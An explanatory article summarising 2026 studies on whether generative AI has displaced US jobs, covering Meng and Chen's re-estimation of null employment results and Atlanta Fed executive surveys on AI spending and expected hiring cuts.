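Several studies of national data, including one by the Budget Lab at Yale, have found no clear relationship between AI exposure and employment. These studies could still have missed job losses caused by AI. In *How Much Labour Displacement Do the Null Results on Generative AI Rule Out?*, Meng and Chen (2026) calculated how large those losses could be.

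Between late 2024 and mid-2026, employed US adults spent 4.1% to 6.3% of their working hours using generative AI and reported saving 1.4% to 2.2% of their hours. That is about 36 minutes saved for every 100 minutes of use. If employers cut jobs in proportion to the hours saved, employment would fall by only about 2%, spread unevenly across occupations. A loss that small is hard to detect in a national survey.

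Meng and Chen then re-estimated two of the comparisons. In the one based on the Budget Lab's work, the data rule out only job losses above 0.39 per unit of AI time. If employers turned all the saved time into job cuts, the loss would be 0.36. In the other comparison, the limit is 0.45 and the loss from full conversion would be 0.35. The data are therefore compatible both with no job losses and with employers turning all the saved time into job cuts.

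These data do limit how large the job losses so far could be. If AI takes up 5% of working hours, a response of 0.39 means about 2% fewer jobs, so under the same assumptions the data would rule out an average loss of, say, 10%. The calculation relies on the strong assumptions that AI use rises in proportion to an occupation's exposure and that every occupation responds in the same way. The researchers also made some of their choices after seeing the results.

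### What executives expect

Surveys of executives also point to small losses. *How Much Are Firms Spending on AI* (Barrero, Bloom and colleagues, 2026) reports on surveys of senior US executives for the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta. In March 2026, the executives expected AI to reduce their hiring of workers with college degrees by 0.8% over the next 12 months, and their hiring of workers without them by 1.1%. In an earlier survey, they expected AI to raise productivity by 2.25% over three years and to cut headcount by 1.2%.

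Putting the last two figures into the basic formula gives a demand elasticity of about 0.46. Executives therefore expect AI to raise sales a little, on average, but not enough to keep all their current staff busy. The survey had no questions about separate functions, so the average could combine growing sales teams with shrinking support teams.

Spending on AI varies widely between firms. The average was expected to reach $2,068 per employee in 2026, including hardware, training and IT support, but more than half of the executives expected to spend $200 or less. Most firms have therefore invested little so far, and their executives' forecasts may change once they use AI more.

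Barrero and colleagues think the employment estimates are too pessimistic. Executives can't report on jobs at companies that don't exist yet, and they may not allow for the extra demand when AI makes people richer. But executives may underestimate the cuts, since many have little experience of AI agents that can do a whole job.
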